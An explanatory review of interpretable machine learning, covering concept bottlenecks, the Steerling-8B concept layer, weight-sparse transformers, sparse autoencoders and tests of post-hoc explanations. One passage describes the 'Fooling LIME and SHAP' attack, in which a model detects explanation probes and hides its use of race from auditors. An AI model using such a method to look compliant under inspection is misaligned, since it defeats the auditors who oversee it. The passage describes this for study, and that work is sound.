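Developers often impute missing values, which means filling them in with an average or an estimate. If a lender enters the average income of $48,000 for an applicant who left the question blank, a loan officer may later discuss that income as if it were real. For this reason, the satellite experts in Zytek and colleagues' projects asked for every imputed value to be marked. A lender can also mark imputed values, and can give the model a separate feature for "income not stated" so that the effect of a missing answer is visible. The evidence for these remedies comes from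 case reports, which don't compare how well people understand a model with and without the remedies.

### Measuring the effect of each step

Preparing data usually takes several steps, and each can change the effect of the others. Geisler and Binnig (2024), in *Towards Extending XAI for Full Data Science Pipelines*, propose two measures of a step's effect on the model. "Immediate impact" compares models trained just before and just after adding the step. "Leave-out impact" compares a model trained using the full sequence with one trained with only that step removed.

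For each model, their software uses LIME to get feature weights for one case. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the weights for income and debt are 0.2 and 0.1 with no data preparation, and 0.2 and 0.5 with all the preparation steps. Preparation as a whole has raised the weight of debt by 0.4. With every step except imputation, the weights are 0.3 and 0.2. Adding imputation raises the weight of debt by 0.3, which is 75% of the total change, so its leave-out impact is 75%. Imputation also lowers the weight of income by 0.1, but this doesn't count towards the figure because it is at right angles to the overall change, which is only in the weight of debt.

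Geisler and Binnig tested the measures on three datasets with four kinds of model. As expected, imputation had no impact when no values were missing, and rescaling mattered much less for trees than for neural networks. Removing the step with the most impact reduced performance by 10 to 40 percentage points. But the method only works for steps that a developer can remove without changing the number of features, so it can't yet assess one-hot encoding or PCA, which are among the steps most likely to make a model unreadable. Other feature attribution methods could replace LIME, but the researchers have not compared them or tested whether the measures help engineers.

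### Testing accuracy and understanding together

In 2026, two studies used people's ratings to choose features and then measured accuracy. Both used the questionnaire from *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2025), in which people rate how far they agree with statements such as "I know what this feature measures." Some statements are about whether a feature is important or fair to use, so the score measures approval as well as understanding.

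The studies used one dataset about customers leaving a phone company and another about identifying smokers from medical measurements. In the April pilot, the researchers picked the ten most informative features and kept the five that people rated easiest to understand. With these five, accuracy was lower than with the five most informative features in three of four comparisons, by at most 1.5 percentage points, and slightly higher in the fourth.

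The second study, *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2026), also tested the resulting explanations on people. With random forests, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for the two outcomes) differed by less than 0.15 points between the understandable and the most informative feature sets on both datasets. Correlation between features may partly explain this. For example, the understandable set for phone customers left out how long they had been with the company but included their total charges, which tend to grow with time.

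Sixty people compared pairs of explanations for the same prediction and chose the one they understood better. The estimated chance of choosing the explanation with understandable features was 64.5% for predictions about phone customers and 71.5% for predictions about smoking. Another 59 people rated explanations one at a time on a scale from 10 to 50. The average ratings of the two kinds of explanation differed by only 1.03 and 0.08 points, and neither difference was statistically significant. Neither test checked whether people had understood the explanations correctly, so a preference for "weight" over "serum creatinine" doesn't show that readers could predict what the model would do if the weight changed.

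Limiting the model to five features affected accuracy much more than choosing understandable ones. On the medical data, a forest with all 24 features had an average balanced accuracy of 83.1%, compared with about 75.5% for either set of five. On the phone data, the five-feature forests did slightly better than an untuned forest with all 19. Keeping an explanation short can therefore reduce accuracy even when every feature in it is easy to understand.

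The main argument against hand-made features is that they discard information. When Caruana and colleagues gave their pneumonia GAM ranges that medical experts had drawn up for an earlier model, such as ages 18–39 and 40–54, its AUC was about 0.01 lower than with the original numbers. The age grouping was not needed for readability, because exact age is as easy to understand as an age range and a GAM can display it as a curve.

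Zytek and colleagues caution that if developers use only features people already consider meaningful, the model can't discover unexpected connections, some of which could be scientifically valuable. The loss in performance may also be larger for images and sound, where useful features are hard to write down by hand; some neural networks learn human-labelled concepts instead. For tabular data, the examples so far suggest a small loss. Zytek told Zewe that retraining the child-welfare model on interpretable features had an almost negligible effect on performance. In the MIT lecture, housing models with original and automatically engineered features both had an R² of about 0.85. These are individual examples, so developers still have to compare both kinds of features on their own task.

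### What to document

In the April pilot, people found "hearing (left)" the hardest feature in the medical dataset, harder than any blood test. Rossberg and colleagues think this was because the measurement scale was unfamiliar. A plain feature name is of little use to people who don't know whether 2 means good or bad hearing. The researchers recommend accessible documentation of such scales.

For the lender's count of missed payments, an entry might look like this:

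| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Definition | Payments more than 30 days late in the 12 months before the application |
| Source | Monthly credit records, available on the day of the decision |
| Missing values | "No credit history" is a separate category and never counts as zero |
| Related features | Replaces 12 monthly columns for days late |
| Alternative rejected | Total days late: 0.3 points more accurate, but harder to explain |
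| Known weakness | Ignores repeated delays of 30 days or less |

The target needs an entry too. For the health score, the entry could have read: "Total medical costs next year, used in place of health need; assumes that equally sick patients cost the same." Doctors and health systems could have checked that assumption against their own records before using the score.

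## Neural networks trained to be readable

Developers can choose readable features for a table because someone can name its columns. A colour photo of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers, none of which means much alone. Short formulas fail on both images and language. A developer who wants a readable model for such data can keep the neural network but constrain its training to make at least one part of it readable.

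### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck is a layer that makes a network's output depend on named, human-readable concepts. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, used one to grade arthritis from knee X-rays. A deep network turns the X-ray into ten scores for things radiologists look for, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. A much smaller network then turns the scores into a grade without access to the image. Another of their models recognises 200 bird species from 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour.

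Training has two losses. The concept loss measures how far the scores are from the concept labels that people have given each image, and the task loss measures how far the final prediction is from the right answer. Koh and colleagues compared three ways to combine them. Independent training teaches the second stage from the true labels, while sequential training teaches it from the scores of a finished first stage. Joint training adjusts both stages at once to minimise

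task loss + λ × concept loss

where a smaller λ gives the network more freedom to depart from the labels.

| Training | Knee X-rays, typical error in grade | Birds, wrong species |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on X-rays, perhaps because radiologists use the same ten concepts to decide the grade. On birds, it raised the error rate by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points.

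A doctor can also correct the model's concept scores. If the model has scored a smudge as a bone spur, the doctor changes that score and the second stage recalculates the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections and found that accuracy rose well above that of an ordinary network. A correction shows how the model's output changes with a score, but the disease may not change in the same way, since swelling, for example, could help predict arthritis without causing it.

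Training these networks requires a large number of concept labels, which few fields already have. The knee dataset has ten concepts labelled for each of 36,369 X-rays, or over 360,000 labels, and the bird dataset has 112 attributes for each of 11,788 photos, or about 1.3 million.

### Leakage

Researchers call it leakage when a concept score carries more information than its name suggests. Suppose two species have identical attribute labels, including black wings, so the true attributes can't distinguish them. Joint training still favors any difference in the first stage's scores that helps the second stage, so the "black wings" score might settle at 0.91 for one species and 0.97 for the other. Both scores correctly indicate black wings, but the second stage can use the gap to identify the species. A person reading the scores would have no reason to suspect this, and "correcting" both to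 1 would make the prediction worse.

Checking concept accuracy does not detect leakage. In the bird experiment, joint training had the lowest concept error of the three methods, 3.1%, with λ at only 0.01. Its better species predictions may come partly from leakage or from concept scores that suit the task better.

*Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) compares the remedies. Independent training keeps the concepts closest to their human meaning, but it tends to predict less well because the second stage is trained on perfect labels and then has to work with imperfect scores. Sequential training avoids that mismatch and reduces leakage, since the first stage isn't trained to produce scores that help the second. The second stage can still use any extra information in the scores. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes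 a stricter design, in which the network must also be able to predict each internal value from its concept alone, so the value can carry little other information.

Even without leakage, the score for a concept may not be based on that concept in the image. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu (2021) applied post-hoc methods to trained bottlenecks and found that the concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input. This evidence is only suggestive, because every post-hoc method that Bilodeau and colleagues tested on images performed close to guessing. But the bird labels would encourage this fault, because Koh and colleagues gave all birds of a species the same attributes by majority vote. A crow with its wings out of view still had the label "black wings". The network could do well by recognising the crow and inferring that its wings were black, and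 would then wrongly report black wings on a crow with white ones.

### Using concepts the network already has

Some researchers avoid concept labels by starting from an already trained network. *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (2024) extracts recurring patterns from one of the network's layers, and a person then names each pattern by looking at the images that activate it most. Naming patterns this way is slow, and impractical for large numbers of concepts.

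A method that MIT researchers introduced in 2026 likewise extracts concepts the network has already learned and limits each prediction to five of them, few enough for a doctor to realistically check. The limit also leaves fewer places for hidden information, although the exact value of each concept's score can still carry some.

### Labelling a trillion words of text

Guide Labs, an American company, applied the idea to a language model in 2026. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes the model, Steerling-8B, which has about eight billion parameters, or adjustable numbers. Guide Labs itself ran the tests of the model.

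Nobody could label that much text by hand, so the company automated the work. A language model read 44 million short passages and attached about 500 million tags, such as "anime" or "how-to". Software grouped the 14 million distinct tags into 80,000 clusters and discarded about 17,000 incoherent ones. The language model named the rest, and the company merged near-duplicates to get a library of 33,732 concepts. A smaller model then used this library to label a corpus of 1.5 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

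The labels are rough. When a language model rated them on passages that the labelling model had not seen, the average score was 2.94, on a scale where 1 means the concept is absent and 3 means it is moderately present. Human raters gave related samples scores about 0.4 points higher than the language model did. Each label also applies to a whole passage, so it doesn't show which words express the concept.

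To find out whether the concepts mean anything to people, the researchers chose 100 and listed the words most characteristic of each one's passages. Nine people saw only these words and tried to name the concept. They found a recognisable concept in 55% of their attempts, a borderline one in 27% and nothing coherent in 17%. For 34 of the concepts, eight people then rated several possible names without knowing where each came from:

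| Source of the name | Average fit (1–5) |
|---|---|
| Guide Labs' library | 3.98 |
| Another participant | 3.50 |
| Concept with a similar label | 2.72 |
| Neighbouring concept in a library catalogue | 2.08 |

The machine-written names were therefore at least as good as human ones, though for some concepts there was little to name. The study tested the library against text, not against Steerling-8B's internal workings. For those, Madsen and colleagues had a language model rate how well each concept's name matched the tokens that the concept makes more likely. The average rating was 3.77 out of 5.

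### The concept layer

Most language models write one token at a time, but Steerling-8B is a diffusion model, which fills in blanks within blocks of 64 tokens. In both designs, a stack of layers turns the text so far into a list of numbers, and a final step converts the list into a score for every possible next token. Guide Labs put its concept layer just before that final step. The layer splits the list into three parts: a weighted sum of the 33,732 named concepts, a weighted sum of 101,196 unnamed concepts that the model learns on its own, and a residual.

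Because the final step only multiplies and adds, each token's score is an exact sum of contributions from named concepts, unnamed concepts and a residual. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the token "insulin" scores 4.3. The concept "diabetes treatment" might contribute 2.1, "clinical tone" 0.4, the other named concepts −0.3, the unnamed concepts 1.5 and the residual 0.6.

The model needs the unnamed parts because no concept library covers everything in language, but it can also use them to bypass the named concepts. Training therefore penalises overlap between named and unnamed concepts and randomly switches off parts of the residual. To limit leakage, it also replaces the model's concept scores with the true labels, always at first and then gradually less often. In a smaller trial that phased out the true labels completely during the main training, the match between concepts and their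 names stalled at about 2.6 out of 5, compared with 3.7 when the labels were still used half the time.

### What the layer costs

Madsen and colleagues trained small diffusion and ordinary left-to-right models, with and without the concept layer, and found that the layer adds a small overhead that stays fixed as the model grows. This is expected because, with a fixed library, the concept layer grows in proportion to the network's width, while the rest grows with the square of the width times the number of layers. The layer makes up about 89% of the parameters in a 10-million-parameter model and 4% in Steerling-8B.

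This evidence is better for ruling out a rapidly growing performance penalty than for measuring the actual penalty. The small models used between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations each, and Steerling-8B used about 250 times the top of that range. The fitted trends suggest that models with the layer catch up with those without it as they grow, but Madsen and colleagues attribute this to the smallest models, for which the library is disproportionately large. Their preferred formula predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B. The actual loss was 2.72, which is equivalent to giving the correct token about 10% less probability than predicted.

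At full size, the comparison is with other developers' models, which had 2 to 16 times as much training computation. These are average scores on two sets of standard tests, the first for base models and the second after training to follow instructions:

| Model | Base, seven tests | Instruction-tuned, six tests |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
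| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | – |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The base model of Steerling-8B is about 11% below the average of its peers, which is roughly what Guide Labs claims. The instruction-tuned version, the kind most people would use, is 26% below. Neither figure measures the effect of the concept layer alone, because Steerling-8B also had less computation and little mathematics or code in its main training data, and a badly chosen schedule for hiding words damaged its general knowledge partway through training. Comparing it with a model trained in the same way but without the layer would show the layer's effect.

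### Whether the concepts drive the output

When Guide Labs released Steerling-8B in February, a critic argued in a forum post of the same name that training a network to match labelled concepts could make it look interpretable without those concepts affecting its decisions. More generally, if developers train a model on the same signal they use to inspect it, the signal may improve while the behaviour behind it stays the same.

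This objection does not hold for the last step, where deleting the contribution of "diabetes treatment" lowers the score for "insulin" by exactly 2.1. It is stronger when applied to what a concept contains. Madsen and colleagues accept that a concept named "sports" could also carry hidden information about gender. The name would then be incomplete, although the concept's contribution to the score would still be exact.

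It is also unclear how much the named concepts contribute to the model's output. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the release announcement, attributes over 84% of the contribution to each token to the concept layer, and the August paper reports 87.6% for the final base model. Both figures include the unnamed concepts, so a model could score 100% without using any named ones. In the insulin example, the same formula gives 3.7 out of 4.3, or 86%, although the named concepts supply only 2.2, or 51%.

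The most direct evidence comes from interventions. The researchers took 72 random concepts, added each one's direction to the network's internal state, and had a language model rate the resulting text from 0 to 2. These results are from the end of the main training:

| Method | Concept present | Quality of text |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.03 | 1.11 |
| Describing the concept in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 |
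| Adding the concept internally | 1.07 | 0.97 |

The internal concepts can change what the model writes, though with some loss of quality. But roughly a third of them never became active in the concept layer, however strongly the researchers injected them. Guide Labs then added training that rewarded the model for activating an injected concept and using words associated with it. In the final base model, the concept score rose to 1.25 and the quality score to 1.06. A shorter run without this training had already reached a concept score of 1.21, so the effect doesn't depend on training the model to respond to injected concepts.

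These tests show that a concept can steer a passage towards a topic. Explaining a particular answer is harder, because the model may store the same information in several places. After instruction tuning, the measured overlap between named and unnamed concepts rose from 1.55 to 2.86, so suppressing a named concept may leave much of its content in the unnamed ones.

### Beneath the concept layer

Steerling-8B has 32 ordinary neural network layers below the concept layer, and nothing in its training makes them readable. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim that people can understand the whole model. If a doctor asks for a child's dose and the model outputs "250 mg", the concept layer might show that "paediatric dosing" contributed most. The doctor still could not tell whether the lower layers had calculated the dose from the child's weight or repeated a common number.

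Guide Labs offers two other views of an answer. One finds training passages that resemble the answer, though the researchers do not claim that those passages caused it. The other uses Integrated Gradients to score the words of the prompt, with a blank token as the baseline. Blank tokens appeared constantly in the model's training, so this baseline is more meaningful than it would be in most language models. Even so, Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem about what such scores can reveal still applies.

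Even the readable layer produces a great deal to read. Each token can draw on up to 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts, so a 500-token answer can have as many as 80,000 contributions, four-fifths of them from unnamed concepts. Guide Labs adds up the contributions by passage and ranks them, so a reader sees a short list of the largest.

### Setting most weights to zero

OpenAI researchers tried to make the lower layers readable too. A neural network's weights are the connections between its units. In an ordinary network nearly all of them are nonzero, so each unit takes part in many unrelated tasks. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), the researchers trained small language models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand remained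 nonzero.

The researchers then looked for circuits, the small parts of a network that each carry out one identifiable task. They wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they removed as many units as they could while keeping the model accurate. They removed a unit by freezing it at its average value. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. A circuit kept working when the researchers removed everything else, and the model did badly on the task when they removed only the circuit.

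One task is to close a piece of quoted text with the same mark that opened it, single or double. The whole circuit has 12 units and 9 connections:

1. Near the start of the network, one neuron becomes active at any opening quotation mark. A second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. Several layers later, an attention head, a component that copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, uses the first neuron's signal to locate the opening mark.
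3. The head copies the second neuron's signal from there to the end of the text.
4. A positive signal makes the model write a double mark, and a negative one a single mark.

A circuit explains the computation itself, which a list of concepts does not. It can also predict mistakes, and a successful prediction about new inputs is better evidence of understanding than a small diagram. One model decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text and comparing the result with a threshold. Two brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but in 100 tokens only 0.02. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would make errors on a long enough nested list, and it did. Long nested lists also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability.

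The researchers worked out only three circuits by hand, which took about a day each. They chose these circuits because they looked simple. The third, which tracks whether a variable holds text or a set, was only partly clear. On more complex tasks, the networks still spread concepts over several units that also do other things.

In a network of fixed size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Enlarging the network while keeping the same number of non-zero weights makes the circuits smaller and the predictions better, but sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues also found it hard to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and Steerling-8B has hundreds of times that many. They think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

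Researchers have begun to use sparse models to help interpret ordinary ones. In one experiment, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between the two models' internal signals. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and passed the change across a bridge to the ordinary model, which then became much more likely to write the other type. The researchers call these results preliminary.

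### Reading one weight at a time

A circuit explains what some weights do in one task, but the same weights may do something else in other text. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether a single weight has one describable use across all the text a model handles. They deleted a weight, found the places where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. Deleting one weight in a model trained on children's stories changed predictions most around words such as "called" and "shouted".

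Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested each rule by deleting the weight, then restoring it only where the rule applied, and separately only where it did not. The first restoration had to undo at least 75% of the increase in loss caused by the deletion, and the second could undo at most 25%. Suppose deleting the weight raises the loss by 10 units. If restoring it where the rule applies removes 8 of those units and restoring it everywhere else removes 1, the rule accounts for 80% of the effect and misses 10%, so it passes both tests. They also rejected rules that covered more than half of all text.

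In repeat tests on ten fresh samples, 15% of the non-zero weights in OpenAI's sparse model passed reliably, as did 9.6% in a sparse model trained on stories. The rates in two ordinary models were 1.5% and 0.4%. The paper's summary gives a higher range of 12 to 31% for sparse models. Under the strict test, most of the surviving weights have no short description even in the sparse models, although about a quarter of those with the largest effects do. A rule describes only when a weight matters, so someone still has to work out what the weight does in those cases.

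### Why one group reports a fixed cost and the other a trade-off

Guide Labs left the main network unchanged and added a readable layer at the end. The network can compute in any way, as long as its result can be split into named concepts, unnamed concepts and a residual. Most of the overhead comes from the extra layer, which makes up a smaller share of the model as the model grows. OpenAI's researchers instead restricted every step of the computation, so their models lose some of the connections that make ordinary networks efficient.

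Guide Labs also found a trade-off when it tightened its own constraint. In a smaller trial, it trained a model without the residual, so everything had to pass through the named and unnamed concepts. Accuracy on a test of common-sense sentence completion fell from about 36% to 31%, where guessing would give 25%, and the company kept the residual. Switching off the residual in the finished model did little harm on several tests, but the model had already benefited from it during training. The small fixed loss in performance therefore applies to a readable layer with an unnamed way around it, and nobody has yet measured at that scale how much performance a model would lose by using named concepts alone.

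## Tests of explanations given after training

Most neural networks in use have neither a concept layer nor sparse weights, so people can explain them only after training. There is no known correct explanation to check the result against. If a heat map over a chest X-ray highlights the lungs, the network may be using the lungs, or the explanation method may highlight whatever stands out in a picture. A doctor's impression that the map looks right is weak evidence, because an accurate map would look wrong if the network relied on a watermark. Researchers have therefore designed tests that don't depend on how convincing an explanation looks.

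### Scrambling the weights

A saliency map is a heat map of the pixels that supposedly mattered most to a network's output. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues reasoned that the map should change if the network does. They took a trained image classifier and replaced the weights of its last layer with random numbers, then worked back layer by layer to the first, drawing a new map at each step. Two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, produced nearly the same maps until the randomization reached the lowest layers, although the network could no longer classify anything. Their maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which traces an image's outlines without using a trained network. Simpler maps, based on how steeply the output changes with each pixel, did change.

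This test can expose a bad method, but passing it doesn't show that a method is good. A method that turned the weights into meaningless speckles would pass, because changing the weights would change the speckles.

Later methods have similar problems. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025), feature attribution, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The paper compares the field to brain imaging in 2009, when researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs, because it checked many small regions without correcting for the number of checks. With 50,000 regions and a false alarm rate of one in a thousand, about 50 will appear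 active by chance.

### Planting a known rule

Researchers can also build a model whose rule they know and see whether the explanation reveals it. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack and colleagues, 2020) used this design as an attack. LIME and SHAP feed a model altered copies of a case, and these copies are often unrealistic. An altered loan application might combine an income of $15,000 with a mortgage of $900,000. Slack and colleagues trained a detector to tell real records from altered copies. Their model then used race to decide real cases and a harmless feature to decide altered copies.

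On data about reoffending, LIME ranked the harmless feature as most important, even though race had determined every decision on real cases. The attack also worked on SHAP, though less completely. More realistic copies would make the attack harder, but an outside auditor who receives only the explanations would have no sign that anything was wrong. Because these models were built to deceive, the result is weak evidence of how often LIME misleads a developer examining a model that was not.

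### Changing the part said to matter

A lender can test the explanation that a refusal depended mainly on a missed payment by removing the missed payment from the application and running the model again. Researchers apply the same idea inside a network by deleting a component, or replacing its activity with activity recorded on another input, and seeing how the output changes.

If deleting information from inside a network changes its output, that shows the network uses the information. Finding the information with a probe is weaker evidence. A probe is a small classifier trained to read some property, such as the language of a text, from a network's internal numbers. As Madsen and colleagues point out, a successful probe shows that the information is there but not that the network uses it.

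A deletion with no effect is harder to interpret than one that changes the output. Suppose a network has two components that each detect a hospital's watermark, and either is enough to raise the predicted risk. Deleting only one changes nothing, so a researcher might conclude that the network ignores the watermark. Only deleting both would reveal the watermark's effect. A deletion can also push the network into a state that never occurs in normal use, and the output may then change for reasons unrelated to the explanation being tested.

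### Sparse autoencoders

To run such tests on a language model, researchers first need to find meaningful parts to change. Single neurons are often poor candidates because they respond to several apparently unrelated things. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by representing each concept as a pattern across several neurons. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives a toy example in which neurons 1 and 2 together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread".

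A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate these patterns. At one layer of the small language model Gemma-2-2B, for example, each token has a list of 2,304 numbers. The autoencoder learns 73,728 directions and rewrites each list as a weighted sum of a few of them, perhaps 160. In the standard version, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (z₁ + z₂ + … )

where x is the original list, x̂ is the reconstruction and each z is the weight on one direction, which can't be negative. The second term pushes most of the weights to zero. Researchers call the directions "features", although they are not input variables. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, extracted many readable directions from a language model with a single layer, and other teams soon applied the method to much larger models.

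According to Astral Codex Ten, a direction that researchers had labelled "God" might, on closer inspection, respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection to God.

Repeating the method with a different random seed also gave different results. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained sparse autoencoders with 131,000 directions each on the same data from the language model Llama 3 8B, and only about 30% of the directions matched. The other 70% may still be meaningful, because if a model has millions of concepts, two runs may each find a different sample of real ones. Checking whether this is the case requires knowing in advance which concepts the model has.

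### Autoencoders on planted directions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, created artificial data whose underlying directions they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and built each data point by adding about 20 of them. They then trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder on the data, each with 3,200 directions to learn and a target of 20 active at a time. An original direction counted as found if its cosine similarity with some learned direction was above 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

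When all planted directions were equally common, three of the four autoencoders reconstructed about 67% of the variation in the data but found almost none of the directions (one found 3 of 3,200). The fourth, called TopK, found 99.9% of them, so the task was solvable. TopK keeps a fixed number of directions active for every data point, and the researchers think this limit allows fewer alternative solutions.

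In real language, some concepts are far more common than others. When the researchers reproduced this imbalance, TopK found 43% of the planted directions and the other three found 7–9%, almost all of them the most common. Reconstruction was about 71% for all four, so a developer who checked only that would have had no reason to prefer TopK. None of the four would have been much use for finding a rare concept, which is a serious weakness in a safety tool because dangerous behaviour may well be rare.

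The artificial directions occurred independently of one another, unlike concepts in real text. Korznikov and colleagues argue that correlations would only make the task harder.

### Partly random autoencoders

The same researchers then used real language models, where nobody knows the true directions, to compare ordinary sparse autoencoders with versions in which one component stayed at or near its random starting values. If the usual tests measure real discovery, these versions should do much worse.

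One test measures how easy the directions are to describe. A language model reads up to 15 texts that strongly activate a direction and writes a short description. A second copy of the model then reads 100 new texts, half of which activate the direction, and uses the description to guess which ones do. The guesses averaged 90% correct for a fully trained autoencoder and 88% for one whose directions had to stay close to their random starting points.

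Another test checks whether researchers can change one fact in a model without changing related facts. For example, they transfer some of the weights for "Tokyo" into the model's processing of "Paris". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. On this test, the trained autoencoder scored 0.72 and the nearly random one scored 0.73.

Training could still change the directions a good deal, so "nearly random" overstates the handicap. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, but a direction at that limit can still have a similarity of 0.6 with a target at right angles to the start. Versions with completely fixed random directions did clearly worse on some tests. They scored 0.57 to 0.62 on editing facts, and one reconstructed 58% of the variation, compared with 85% for its fully trained equivalent.

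But on a test of whether a single direction can identify a concept such as a text's sentiment, an autoencoder with completely random directions scored 0.70, the same as the trained one. Among tens of thousands of directions, some will match almost any concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests rather than a verdict on sparse autoencoders, and suggest that any new design should have to beat the random versions by a wide margin.

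### Simple methods as competitors

An imperfect explanation could still be useful, so researchers also test whether sparse autoencoders do practical tasks better than methods that need less computation. One such method averages a network's internal numbers over texts about cats, subtracts the average over other texts, and uses the difference as the direction for "cat". Another is to prompt the model to write about cats.

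Sparse autoencoders have mostly done poorly in these comparisons. On AxBench, which tests how well methods detect concepts in a model and steer its output towards them, they did worse than even simple baselines. *Methodological disaster zone*, a Stanford page of notes on a rap about the field, cites this result and adds that advanced methods are often no better than simple data analysis. Astral Codex Ten reports the same pattern for lie detection.

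The comparison is a little unfair to autoencoders, because the simpler methods require an investigator to name a concept first and collect examples of it. An autoencoder may suggest a possibility that nobody had considered, which the investigator can then check with the simpler methods.

### Tracing a circuit

Circuit tracing tries to show how a model gets from one concept to the next on a single prompt, which a list of active concepts doesn't show. Researchers replace parts of the model with a more readable substitute, related to a sparse autoencoder, and calculate how much each active direction contributes to later ones and to the output. They remove the weak connections, group the remaining directions by meaning, and test the resulting diagram by changing directions in the original model.

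Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Its diagram of the steps ran from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the internal signal for Texas with the one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence for the middle step, because a model that had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin would not be expected to change its answer in this way.

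The researchers got a satisfying insight from about a quarter of their prompts, and said that even the successful diagrams captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. So a regulator who needs an explanation of one specific answer usually couldn't get one from this method. Sparse training can produce smaller circuits, but only in networks built for the purpose.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

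A circuit that passes every test may not be the only one that does. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for rival explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could compute this in several ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is 1 but not both, or check separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first" and combine the results.

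The researchers removed parts of the network in every possible combination and found 85 circuits that still gave the right answer every time. For each neuron in each circuit, they then listed every logical operation that matched the neuron's activity. Each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations on average, giving over 45,000 explanations of a network with six hidden neurons.

They also started from the other direction, with two possible algorithms, and looked for neurons that might carry out their steps. To check a match, they took a neuron's value from one input and inserted it while the network processed another. The output had to change exactly as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

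Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the typical number found by starting from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because less of the network was idle, but the decline stopped at about four operations. In a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

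Many of the circuits in these counts are similar, since 85 circuits in such a small network must overlap heavily. The basic circuit test also checks only whether a circuit works alone, not whether the network fails without it. Méloux and colleagues think stricter criteria, such as this second check, could help, and they acknowledge that toy networks differ drastically from large language models. They add, reasonably, that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scale should show why.

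An engineer may not care which explanation is correct if they all predict the same behaviour, but the choice matters when their predictions differ for untested inputs. For example, two circuits might both account for a model's refusal of dangerous requests in English, but only one might apply to requests in Bengali.

### Returning to single neurons

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that the idea of superposition had been a mistake. His argument starts with a famous neuron in an early image model that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers had long treated it as proof that networks mix unrelated concepts, but Cammarata now thinks it detects pointed, V-shaped outlines. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not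 to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

The same article reports that in 2023 Cammarata could interpret 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. Using modern AI tools, Cammarata now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. For Qwen3-32B, a more recent model, IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports an estimate near 90%, counting each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. Another 7% or so have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained.

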